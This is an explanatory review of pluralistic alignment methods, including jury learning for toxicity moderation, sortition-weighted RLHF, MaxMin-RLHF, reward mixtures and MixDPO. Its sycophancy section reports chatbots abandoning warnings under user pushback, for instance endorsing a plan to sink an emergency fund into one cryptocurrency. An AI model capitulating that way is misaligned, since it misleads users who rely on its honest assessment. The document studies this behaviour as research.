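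Majority voting favours some annotators' views over others without anyone having to decide whose views should count. The outcome depends on who happened to take the labelling job, a group that Gordon and colleagues call the "implicit jury". Forum operators often use datasets that other people collected, so they may not know that the users they care about most would object to the labels. Gordon and colleagues argue that developers are responsible for choosing explicitly whose labels count. A developer who thinks every annotator should count equally can still build a jury on that basis, but would have to state that choice.

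"Jury Learning" considers two simpler alternatives. A classifier can output the share of annotators who would call a comment toxic, but the operator still wouldn't know who disagrees. The operator could also collect a new dataset from the right people, but that is expensive and requires knowing in advance whose views are missing. The operator would also have to collect the data again whenever the community changed.

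### Predicting how each annotator would vote

Jury learning can use an existing dataset if the dataset records who gave each label and some of that person's traits. Gordon and colleagues used toxicity ratings, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), that Kumar and colleagues had collected from 17,280 annotators. Each annotator had rated at least 20 comments and reported traits such as gender, race, age, education and political affiliation.

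Only a few people in the dataset have rated any given comment, and nobody has rated a new one, so the system must predict the missing ratings. A streaming service similarly predicts whether a subscriber will enjoy a film, but it can usually draw on what other subscribers thought of that film. For a new comment, the system has to start from the text.

Gordon and colleagues therefore joined a text model to a recommender network. The text model is BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, which they first trained further on a large toxicity dataset. The recommender is a Deep & Cross Network, a design for predicting what individual users will like. It receives three kinds of embedding, which are lists of numbers that the system learns during training:

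- The content embedding represents the comment, so that comments with similar wording or meaning get similar numbers.
- The group embeddings represent the annotator's recorded traits, and everybody with the same trait shares them.
- The annotator embedding belongs to one person and captures how that person differs from others with the same traits.

The network joins these lists end to end. Its "cross" layers multiply features together, so it can learn, for example, that older women react more strongly than other people to one kind of insult. Its "deep" layers pick up less regular patterns. The network outputs a predicted rating for that annotator and comment, and training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The researchers trained the whole model for two passes through the data. They then froze the text model, since such models soon begin to fit the quirks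 of their training examples, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

The group embeddings let the system use other annotators' ratings when it has few from a particular person. If a retired conservative has rated only 20 comments, the system also draws on the ratings of other retired people and other conservatives. If it relied on those ratings too heavily, though, it would predict the group's typical opinions even for an annotator whose opinions are unusual.

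### From predictions to a verdict

The jury has twelve seats by default, the usual size of an American jury, but the developer can choose any number if the dataset contains enough people. The developer can define a seat by one trait or several, for example by reserving it for a Black LGBTQ+ woman. In an example from Stanford HAI, the moderator of a parenting forum might want half the jurors to be women and eight of the twelve to be parents.

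The system then draws annotators at random to fill the seats, predicts each one's rating and takes the average. It repeats the draw 100 times and uses the median of the 100 averages as its verdict:

$$v(x)=\operatorname*{median}_{b=1,\dots,100}\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i\in J_b}\hat y_i(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the comment, $J_b$ is the jury in draw $b$, and $\hat y_i(x)$ is juror $i$'s predicted rating. If the developer wants a yes-or-no answer, a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic.

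Taking the median protects the verdict from a few bad predictions. Suppose only five juries had averages of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1.1 and 2.5. The mean is 1.25, which would make the comment toxic because of one outlying jury, whereas the median is 0.95. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the median helps less when the system is wrong about most jurors in the same direction.

Repeating the draw also shows how much the verdict depends on which people are drawn. If 85 of the 100 juries find a comment toxic, the other 15 reached a different verdict despite having the same composition. The interface displays this spread, along with each juror's past ratings and position within their group, so a developer can see when a conservative juror isn't typical of conservatives. It also rejects any composition that the dataset has too few people to fill.

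### Changing the jury

A fixed jury may suit some comments better than others. Academic journals choose different reviewers for different papers, and Gordon and colleagues suggest doing the same with conditional juries, whose composition depends on the item. In their sample code, six seats stay the same, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". In another example, members of a news-sharing site agree to reserve four seats for whichever group an article concerns.

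Someone still has to write the rule that detects the topic. A hashtag is a crude signal, since a tweet that insults women without mentioning #metoo would go to the default jury. Gordon and colleagues mention topic modelling, which sorts texts by subject automatically, as an alternative. But the software would then influence who judges each comment, and its errors might be harder to notice than a missing hashtag.

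After a verdict, a developer or an annoyed user may ask how different the jury would have to be to reach the opposite one. The system answers by searching for a counterfactual jury. Let $p_k$ be the number of seats that group $k$ holds now, $p_k^*$ the number it would hold on the new jury, and $s_k$ the rating that the system predicts for the group. When the current verdict is "not toxic", the system solves

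$$\min_{p^*}\sum_k (p_k-p_k^*)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k p_k^*=12,\qquad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k^*s_k>1$$

with every $p_k^*$ a whole number and none below zero.

Suppose one group has eight seats and a predicted rating of 0.6, and another has four seats and a predicted rating of 1.6. The average is $(8\times0.6+4\times1.6)/12\approx0.93$, so the verdict is "not toxic". Moving one seat from the first group to the second raises the average to $(7\times0.6+5\times1.6)/12\approx1.02$, and the verdict becomes "toxic". The squared changes in seat numbers add up to $(8-7)^2+(4-5)^2=2$. Moving two seats would also reverse the verdict, but the sum would be 8, so the system reports the one-seat change.

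A verdict that depends on one seat in twelve is fragile, and a moderator might want to review the comment by hand. When the developer specifies seats by group, the search gives each group a single rating and so ignores disagreement within the group. It also squares the differences, which favours small changes to many groups over a large change to a few, so the "smallest" change does not always replace the fewest jurors. For example, moving two seats from one group to another scores 8, but moving three seats, each between a different pair of groups, scores only 6.

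### How closely the predictions match real people

To test the predictions, Gordon and colleagues held back 5,000 comments with 24,545 ratings. They compared jury learning with a pooled baseline, a BERTweet classifier that gives one prediction per comment regardless of who is judging. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings on the 0-to-4 scale.

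| Annotators | Number in test set | Error of pooled baseline | Error of jury learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,262 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The baseline was much worse at predicting the ratings of Black annotators than those of any other group in the table, and jury learning nearly removed that gap. An average error of 0.61 is still large when the cutoff between toxic and not toxic is 1, so the system will often be wrong about an individual juror.

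Gordon and colleagues also trained a version of the model with each annotator's traits but not their identity, and its error was 0.81. The traits therefore account for only about a third of the improvement over the baseline, and the rest came from modeling individuals. This supports the decision to model people instead of groups. It also weakens the case for choosing jurors by demographic group, because two people who could fill the same seat may rate a comment quite differently. Drawing 100 juries reduces the effect of any one person, but it doesn't make traits more informative about how someone will rate a comment.

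Predictions for whole juries were better. For 550 comments that ten annotators had rated, the researchers treated those ten people as a jury and compared their actual average with the predicted one. The error was 0.27, versus 0.41 for the baseline, which predicted pooled labels. Jury learning has an advantage here because it uses the identities of the ten people judging. Averaging helps because some of the errors in predicting individual jurors cancel out. If all these errors were independent, though, the average of ten predictions should have an error of roughly 0.2, so the system probably makes some of the same mistakes about many jurors. The median offers little protection against such mistakes.

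### What moderators chose

Accurate predictions would matter little if developers chose juries that recreated the usual majority. Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord, and showed them sample comments from a fictional social network. Each moderator designed a twelve-person jury by choosing the jurors' gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 juries, excluding two because the moderators had used "other" to mean "anyone", while the system applied it only to people who had described themselves as "other".

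The implicit jury in the original dataset was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times its share of non-White jurors, which would be roughly three quarters of the seats, and 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors. Of the 16 moderators, 13 said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and 10 had prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. These juries do not mirror the population, and many of the moderators did not intend them to, because they thought people with experience of a particular kind of abuse should have more influence over decisions about it.

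The new juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Annotators had disagreed more often about the comments whose verdicts changed (46.4%) than about the others (37.2%). Jury learning's predictions for the jurors the moderators chose were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for the baseline.

But the 13.6% figure mixes two effects, because the standard classifier differed from jury learning in both its jury and its design, which was less accurate. Running jury learning with the dataset's original mixture of annotators would have shown how many verdicts changed because of the new jurors alone. The study was also small, and its participants worked with a fictional platform and were not accountable to any users.

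### Whether people would accept the verdicts

The moderators also read descriptions of a standard classifier and a jury-based one, and answered questions about the legitimacy of each, meaning their willingness to defer to it and accept its authority. Gordon and colleagues repeated the study with ordinary social media users. They put the legitimacy results in a supplement, so the paper's main text has no figures to support its early suggestion that juries offer algorithms "legitimacy and interpretability benefits".

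Evidence about juries of real users is less encouraging. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users posts and moderation decisions, each attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. The researchers, who included Michael Bernstein, a co-author of the jury learning paper, expected juries to do best. Participants instead considered expert panels more legitimate than either juries or algorithms, and the scores for juries and algorithms were statistically indistinguishable.

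Many participants worried that jurors would impose their own beliefs. One objected that random jurors "could be just about anybody" and said a selection process would make a difference. Jury learning provides such a process, but its jurors are also predictions by an algorithm, and half of the participants who found algorithms least trustworthy said algorithms lack human understanding. Agreement with the decision mattered more than any of these concerns, moving the legitimacy score by about 7.4 points out of 20, compared with a gap of 1.7 points between expert panels and juries. A forum that adopts jury learning should probably expect most of its complaints to come from people who dislike the verdicts, whoever is on the jury.

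### Objections and replies

The developer picks the jury, and Gordon and colleagues accept that this power is open to abuse. A developer who selects racist jurors, deliberately or not, will get a racist classifier. They argue that somebody's choices already shape every classifier, and that an explicit choice is easier to challenge. They want organisations to publish their jury compositions and provide a public version of the tool, so that anyone can test how other juries would decide. They also imagine people challenging a classifier's jury, much as a party in an American court can object when the other side removes a juror on impermissible grounds, such as race. In another example, they describe a site owner who invites community members to agree on the jury's composition.

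The software does not enforce these recommendations. A company could keep its jury secret, or publish it and blame the jurors for unpopular decisions. Gordon and colleagues anticipate the second possibility and insist that the organisation remains accountable for what its classifier does. Their argument is strongest when jury learning is compared with current practice, since users know even less about the annotators behind an ordinary classifier.

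The jurors are also simulated, so they can't learn from one another, whereas members of a real jury hear evidence and argue before they decide. Gordon and colleagues say that they borrowed only two features of a jury, the group of voters and the selection of its members. They also note that discussion has drawbacks, such as a tendency to push groups towards extremes. That is a fair defence of the method, but the method is closer to a targeted opinion poll than to a jury.

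Consent is harder to deal with. Someone who once rated 20 comments for a small payment may be simulated on thousands of juries and never learn how the system voted on their behalf. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover private traits such as sexual orientation from the data, and they propose telling annotators about this risk. They also recommend participatory audits to check whether the predictions represent people accurately. Neither measure would give annotators a right to withdraw or to correct a vote.

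A majority can still prevail inside the jury. In the counterfactual example, four jurors rated the comment 1.6 on average and lost to eight who rated it 0.6. Gordon and colleagues claim only to give developers control over how majorities form, not to abolish them. Unlike a simple vote, averaging the ratings also gives some weight to intensity. If the four had rated the comment 2 on average, the jury's average would have been 1.07 and they would have prevailed with only a third of the seats.

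### From toxicity labels to chatbot responses

A chatbot can answer a question in countless ways, so a jury for language models has to compare responses instead of sorting them into two categories. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) sets out a general form of the idea for evaluating models, which it calls a jury-pluralistic benchmark. Each juror $i$ has a function $j_i(x,y)$ that gives the value of response $y$ to prompt $x$ for that person, and a welfare function combines the jurors' values into one score. One family of welfare functions is

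$$w_\alpha=\left(\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha}+j_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

for $n$ jurors, with the geometric mean as the special case $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0$ the formula gives the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the value for the least satisfied juror.

Suppose eight jurors value response A at 0.8 and four value it at 0.2, while all twelve value response B at 0.55. The averages are 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B, so A wins at $\alpha=0$. At $\alpha=1$, A's score falls to 0.50 and B wins. Raising $\alpha$ therefore lets a developer limit the majority's power without changing who is on the jury. However, the choice of $\alpha$ is as political as the choice of jurors, and the calculation assumes that one person's 0.8 means the same as another's. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* also warns that estimating each juror's function precisely may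 take a lot of data.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, address the worry about who picks the jury. They use sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies, to choose whose preferences train a language model. Their data came from PRISM, a public collection of people's chatbot conversations, with the participants' ratings and demographic traits. The lottery selected a 145-person panel that matched American adults on seven traits to within 10%. It also made the least likely participant's chance of selection as high as possible.

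They tested two versions. The Hard Panel trains the model only on the preferences of the people selected in one draw. The Soft Panel uses everybody's preferences but weights each person by their probability of selection, so somebody with a 50% chance counts five times as much as somebody with a 10% chance. If $L_i$ is the average training loss on person $i$'s comparisons, $\pi_i$ is that person's probability of selection and $k$ is the number of seats, then

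$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{hard}}\right]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

The right-hand side is the Soft Panel's loss, so the Soft Panel amounts to training on the average of all the panels the lottery might draw. In both versions, someone who made a thousand comparisons has no more influence than an equally weighted person who made ten.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and evaluated them against the 75 principles of the public constitution from the 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment. Under six ways of combining the results, the Hard Panel ranked first, and the Soft Panel beat unweighted training on everyone's preferences. The effects were larger in larger models. Oddly, one panel did better than the average of all possible panels, perhaps partly because of a lucky draw. PRISM's representative sample of Americans also did better than the Soft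 Panel, so a lottery may add little when a developer can recruit a good sample.

The lottery also can't deliberately give extra seats to people whom the comments targeted, as the moderators did, because its panel has to mirror the population. The developer still decides which traits have quotas, and the panel's majority can still outweigh everyone else in training. For a general-purpose chatbot, a representative panel is probably easier to defend than one chosen by the company, but a support forum for a small minority has good reason to prefer a jury of its own members.

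Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, keeps the simulated jury and uses it to choose between responses while the model is running. The language model writes several candidates, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To make personal reward models practical, the system learns a small set of shared scoring functions and represents each person by the weights they give those functions. This partly solves the data problem, because adding a juror means estimating only the weights. Freedman reports that earlier researchers needed as few as ten comparisons to do this.

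Freedman tested the voting stage on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose moral priorities she had specified by hand. Juries of 30 chose between responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When jurors came equally from all three centuries, the rules did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, plurality and instant runoff, which depend on first choices, most often picked the sixteenth-century jurors' favourite, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule most often picked the twentieth-century jurors' favourite.

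A developer who publishes the jury's composition but not the voting rule therefore leaves out something that can decide the result, especially when the jury is diverse. Freedman prefers instant runoff because adding a near-copy of a response doesn't change the outcome, which matters because language models produce many paraphrases. The experiment illustrates the problem but can't show how often it would arise with real people, since Freedman invented the jurors' values and the contrast between the centuries.

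The same design allows a jury to change over time. Freedman proposes recruiting new annotators at regular intervals and retiring the oldest ones. If values shift by at most $\delta$ per interval and the jury draws on the last $\omega$ intervals, out-of-date jurors add at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to the distance between the jury's values and the public's. With five intervals, that limit is $2\delta$. Using fewer intervals keeps the jury more current but leaves fewer jurors, so chance has more influence on its makeup.

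Language model researchers also use the word "jury" in another sense. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a "jury" of AI models that grade other models' output, with members selected for each item by how reliably they are expected to match human experts. These members don't represent anyone. They are used to find the expert answer, whereas jury learning is meant for questions that may not have one.

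Even a jury of simulated people gives the user a single answer, however divided its members are. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls "jury pluralism" poorly named because the output may not reflect the range of opinions among the many people who contribute to the decision. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a separate model for each of several reward functions, which together reproduce the splits in people's preferences. It needs no annotator identities or predefined groups, so it avoids some of the privacy problems of jury learning, but a developer can't use it to give particular people more weight. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the question of whose judgements should define success from the question of how a model should respond to disagreement,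 and asks developers to answer both explicitly.

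## Keeping disagreement in the model's output

The methods described so far mostly settle a disagreement before the model answers, by producing a constitution, a policy or a jury's verdict. Pluralistic alignment instead aims for a model that represents human disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* argues that a model that can't be steered away from one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it, and that people deliberate better when they meet a range of ideas.

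### One question, three forms of pluralism

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should expand its car-free streets, when 60% of residents would say yes and 40% would say no. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* defines three ways a model could represent that split.

An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. If $W(x)$ is the set of reasonable answers to question $x$, the model's output is $M(x)=W(x)$. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A developer can impose further limits for safety. On car-free streets, the model would explain that they are quieter and safer, but also that they make life harder for delivery drivers and people who can't walk far.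 It need not mention the 60–40 split. When one view has very little support, though, giving the level of support for each would help avoid a false balance.

A steerable pluralistic model adopts a perspective that someone specifies. Given a question $x$ and an attribute $a$, its response $M(x,a)$ must faithfully reflect $a$. If a user asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the response should follow from that priority regardless of how many residents share it, and might recommend car-free streets with exemptions for disabled drivers.

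A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population $G$ does:

$$P_M(y\mid x)=P_G(y\mid x)$$

A model that reproduces a 60–40 split in a population's opinion would output "yes" in 60% of conversations and "no" in 40%. This is an odd way to give advice, since each user sees only one of the answers, but it suits a researcher who wants to simulate a population or test a survey.

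People seem to accept answers that cover both sides. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang et al., 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI responses on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Some responses gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The two sides' approval of these responses differed by less than 5% on average and was less than 10% below their approval of responses that argued only for their own side. Stray and colleagues aimed for high and equal approval, which can conflict with Overton coverage because adding another group's view never lowers coverage but can lower approval among people who reject that view.

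Earlier systems produced such answers by using a separate summariser to combine the outputs of several community-specific models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to produce these answers directly.

Matching a population's answers is harder. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered survey questions as 640 personas. Their answers differed from the real population's by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, and GPT-6-sol (31 points) was no closer than the older GPT-4.1-mini (30). An error of 31 points could turn the city's 60% support into 29% or 91%. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, no model got the direction of the difference right more than 51 times. Training models on people's actual answers may work better than role-play.

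### Whose disagreement the model represents

Each of the three forms also needs a group of people whose judgements define success. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, the October 2026 survey, distinguishes an aggregate population, a country or region, and a subgroup. Success with one doesn't guarantee success with another. Suppose half the city's residents live in the centre, where 90% want more car-free streets, and half live in the suburbs, where 30% do. A model that reversed the two figures would match the citywide figure of 60% but be wrong by 60 points about each half.

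The survey found 38 cases in which researchers tested one of the three forms against an identified group of people. Eighteen concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only four Overton pluralism. The researchers in those four cases didn't ask which views a particular country or subgroup considers reasonable, so the people in the suburbs might not recognise the "reasonable" case a model makes on their behalf.

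Personalisation is a different goal, because it means fitting each response to one user. A chatbot could predict every user's opinion on car-free streets and still be unable to describe the opinions of residents who never use it, or say how common each opinion is. Matching the population doesn't guarantee good personalisation either. If 60% of residents would say yes and the model answers yes 60% of the time regardless of who is asking, a randomly chosen resident will hear their own opinion in only 52% of conversations (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). With a perfectly personalised model, residents would hear their own opinion every time, but none would learn from it that anybody disagreed.

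### Raising the satisfaction of the worst-served group

Researchers have changed the training objective in several ways to protect views that pooling would lose. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) still train one language model, but make it serve the least satisfied group as well as possible. They first prove that a single reward model must fail some groups. The minimum loss to a group rises with $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $\eta$ is its share of the population.

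Their method starts by sorting annotators into groups. It assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best explains that person's choices, refits each reward model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This requires data that show which comparisons came from the same person. The main model then maximises

$$\min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

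where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$ and the final term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the model to do better by that group's reward model.

In the city, suppose that "yes" is worth 1 to supporters and 0 to opponents, and "no" is worth the reverse. Ignoring the drift penalty, the best policy is to answer yes half the time, because any other mix would leave one side with an average below 0.5. The 60–40 split doesn't affect this result. If a balanced answer is worth 0.7 to both sides, the model gives that answer every time.

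Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2 with film reviews. They constructed preference data in which 80% of the population wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. For a larger test on the model Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 played the annotators. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the larger group's choices 72% of the time and the smaller group's 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The finished models then competed with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

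| Training method | Win rate by group A's preferences | Win rate by group B's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, groups equal in size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, group A ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF trained its reward models on data from equal numbers of users in each group, so the middle row is the fairest comparison. Group B gains eight points there and group A almost nothing, and with only 50 prompts, much of the gain could be due to chance. The groups' preferences in the film-review task were also unusually easy to reconcile, because a review can be both positive and short, whereas a street can't be both open and closed to cars.

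Another difficulty with the objective is that Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Raising all of one group's scores equally would change no prediction, but it could stop the group from counting as the worst served. A developer therefore has to put the groups' scores on a common scale before comparing them, and choosing that scale is a judgement about whose dissatisfaction matters more. *MPO* (2025) adds that the method takes a lot of computation, because it needs several reward models, and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

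### A mixture that reproduces the split

In the mixture of reward functions that *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes, each function $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to 1. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the mixture predicts that the share of people who prefer $y_1$ is

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

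where the bracketed term is 1 if function $j$ scores $y_1$ higher and 0 otherwise. Training tries to minimise the average of $(\hat p-p^*)^2$, where $p^*$ is the share of annotators who actually prefer $y_1$.

When annotators split 60–40 on a question, a single reward function has to predict that they all prefer the same answer, so its squared error is at least $(1-0.6)^2=0.16$. An equally weighted mixture of two functions that favor opposite answers predicts an even split, which reduces the error to 0.01. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reduce it to zero. Across many questions, the number of functions sufficient for an average error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so a mixture can work well without one function per annotator.

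The experiment used four datasets with several judgements of each pair of responses. In three of them the judges were people, and in PersonalLLM they were other models. For each dataset, the researchers trained eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B, one at a time, fitting each new model to the errors left by the earlier ones. On new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single function could by always choosing a side. The improvement tapered off at around six.

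That is a fairly easy benchmark, since a Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split by outputting a probability of 60%. The mixture adds several rankings of the responses, and a developer can train a separate language model on each. The developer can then show users the answers from all the models, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights. These options correspond roughly to the Overton, steerable and distributional forms, respectively. The researchers used each reward model to rank 100 sampled responses to a prompt and found that the rankings differed, but they didn't train the language models.

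The reward functions may not correspond to any real group of people. Infinitely many mixtures of reward functions can produce the same shares, so a function that seems to represent suburban drivers' preferences may only be a convenient way to fit those shares.

### How strongly people prefer

A vote of 60 to 40 also hides whether the 40 care more. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, extend direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the main model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response, minus the same figure for the rejected one. DPO assumes that people pick the chosen response with probability $\sigma(s\Delta)$, where the strength $s$ is the same for every comparison. MixDPO draws $s$ from a distribution $p(s)$, which it learns during training, and minimises

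$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p(s)}\,\sigma(s\Delta)\Big]$$

With $\Delta=2$ and $s$ fixed at 1, the predicted probability is about 88%. If $s$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, its average is still 1, but the prediction falls to about 79%. The model thus becomes less confident when many preferences in the data appear weak.

Imai and colleagues trained the small model Pythia-2.8B on PRISM, the collection of rated conversations that Sana and colleagues also used. On 425 sampled test examples, GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training. Ordinary DPO won 51.1% of the comparisons, while MixDPO won 59.6% with a log-normal distribution of strengths and 62.3% with a gamma distribution. MixDPO also fitted the choices of demographic subgroups better on average. But on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the gamma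 version won 58.2%, against 69.3% for ordinary DPO, so the benefit depends heavily on the dataset and the chosen distribution.

MixDPO is the weakest of these methods at keeping disagreement. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that it models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. It also learns one distribution for the whole dataset, so it can't represent the opponents of car-free streets feeling more strongly than the supporters. If 60% of annotators prefer "yes", the best-fitting model still favours "yes".

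### Plural across users, agreeable to each one

A model could match the city's distribution of opinions perfectly by agreeing with every user. If its users are representative of the city, it would answer yes to 60% of them and no to the other 40%. It would pass the distributional test without showing any user an opinion different from their own.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that deployed chatbots often fail in this way. Tests of pluralism usually measure the marginal distribution, the spread of answers across all conversations, but a user sees the conditional distribution, the answers the model gives to somebody who has expressed that user's opinion. RLHF makes the two differ more, because annotators often prefer responses that agree with them and training amplifies the tendency.

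To measure the problem, they examine each turn $t$ in which a model responds to a user who has pushed back without offering new evidence. Their Pluralistic Repair Score is

$$\mathrm{PRS}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}S_t\,G_t\,R_t$$

where $T$ is the set of such turns. $S_t$ is 1 if the response says that its view is only one of several, and $G_t$ is 1 if it names the conflict with other views or with the evidence. $R_t$ is 1 if the model holds its position with a justification or changes it for a good reason, one half in mixed cases, and 0 if it simply gives in. Because the formula multiplies the three terms, a response that lacks any of them scores 0. In one example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency, and the model warns against it. The user complains that the model is too cautious, and the model then endorses the plan. Both opinions appear in the conversation,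 so a test of coverage might pass it, but its score is 0.

Vishwarupe and colleagues ran 198 two-turn conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three outside annotators coded the results. The model moved towards the user's position in 73.2% of conversations. The annotators judged 49.1% of its revisions to be capitulation and 18.4% to be principled. Its average score was 0.21. GPT-4o did worse on a subset of 100 prompts, moving towards the user 81.4% of the time and scoring 0.14.

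These figures come from older models and from prompts that the researchers wrote to apply pressure, so they don't show how often current chatbots give in during ordinary use. In a third of the prompts the user's original claim was broadly correct, so some movement towards the user may have been reasonable in those cases. The annotators also counted ambiguous revisions as capitulation, which probably inflates the capitulation figure, although Vishwarupe and colleagues call it a lower bound. They concede that the meaning of "principled" is open to dispute. A scorer who accepts only peer-reviewed evidence as a reason to change one's mind will get different results from one who also accepts lived experience.

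The argument is compatible with steerable models. A resident who asks for the best case against car-free streets should get it. The model fails when it tells that resident that the case is right, then tells the next resident that it is wrong.

### Vetoes, prejudice and common rules

Helping the worst-served group can make the outcome much worse for everybody else. Suppose 98% of people value response A at 0.9 and the other 2% value it at 0.2, while everybody values response B at 0.3. A max-min rule chooses B, which lowers the average from about 0.89 to 0.30 to give the 2% an extra 0.1. Defenders can reply that a developer need not go to that extreme. The welfare functions proposed for juries offer a middle course, and a minimum group size would stop a handful of people from controlling the result, though both remedies restore some of the majority's power.

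A small group could also want something dangerous. A developer could apply the max-min rule only to responses that have passed a safety check, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists combining such fairness rules with hard safety limits as an unsolved problem. For mixtures of reward functions, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that removing the functions that disagree unusually often with the population reduces accuracy by only a limited amount. This filter might also remove functions that represent a harmless minority with unusual views.

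People may use steerable models to confirm their prejudices, or the models may supply stereotypes of their own. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards each of 13 American demographic groups. On survey questions where the groups' most common answers differed, unsteered models chose the target group's answer 29.1% of the time. DPO training on the group's real survey answers raised this to 40.6%, but naming the group in the prompt raised it only to 30.2%, so a label alone is a poor guide to what a group thinks.

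With equal amounts of training data, the models improved more for Democrats than for Republicans, and the gap between the two roughly doubled. Training also changed the models' tendency to flatter users, in different ways for different groups, even on posts that gave no clue to anyone's identity. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting these side effects for each group alongside the improvement in fit.

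*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* accepts that developers will have to forbid some perspectives, such as hate speech. The October 2026 survey suggests including questions on which groups barely differ, to catch models that invent differences. These precautions address stereotypes, but a group's real opinions may include real prejudice, and an accurate model would repeat it. Developers then have to decide whether the model should describe the prejudice or argue for it when a user asks for that group's view.

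Some questions need one rule for everyone. If a hospital's triage system gave answers in proportion to doctors' opinions, two patients with the same symptoms could receive different priority by chance. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* concedes that this randomness is undesirable wherever a model's behaviour needs tight control. Pluralists can reply that an adviser doesn't have to decide. A chatbot can give a city council both sides of the argument about car-free streets, and the council can vote. A system that has to act alone, such as a forum's automatic moderator, has to choose, but it could still tell the person whose comment it removed that, say, 40% of the community would have kept it.

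## Is the agreement these methods find real?

Collective Constitutional AI and democratic policy development both look for statements that people on different sides accept, an approach called bridging. Its defenders say that people agree about AI more than their politics would suggest. Critics say that bridging discards contested statements and keeps ones too vague to object to. Both could be partly right, since a statement can win wide support because it names something everybody wants or because it leaves out what they would argue about.

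### Common ground or empty words

The defenders' best evidence is that Huang and colleagues found low polarisation in 2023 across all the statements put to the vote, including those later excluded by their group-aware consensus (GAC) scores. Selecting statements by GAC therefore didn't create the agreement. Participants weren't approving everything either, since GAC ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. The principles also seem to have had some content, because training a model on a list of empty phrases would probably not have made it less biased than the matched comparison model.

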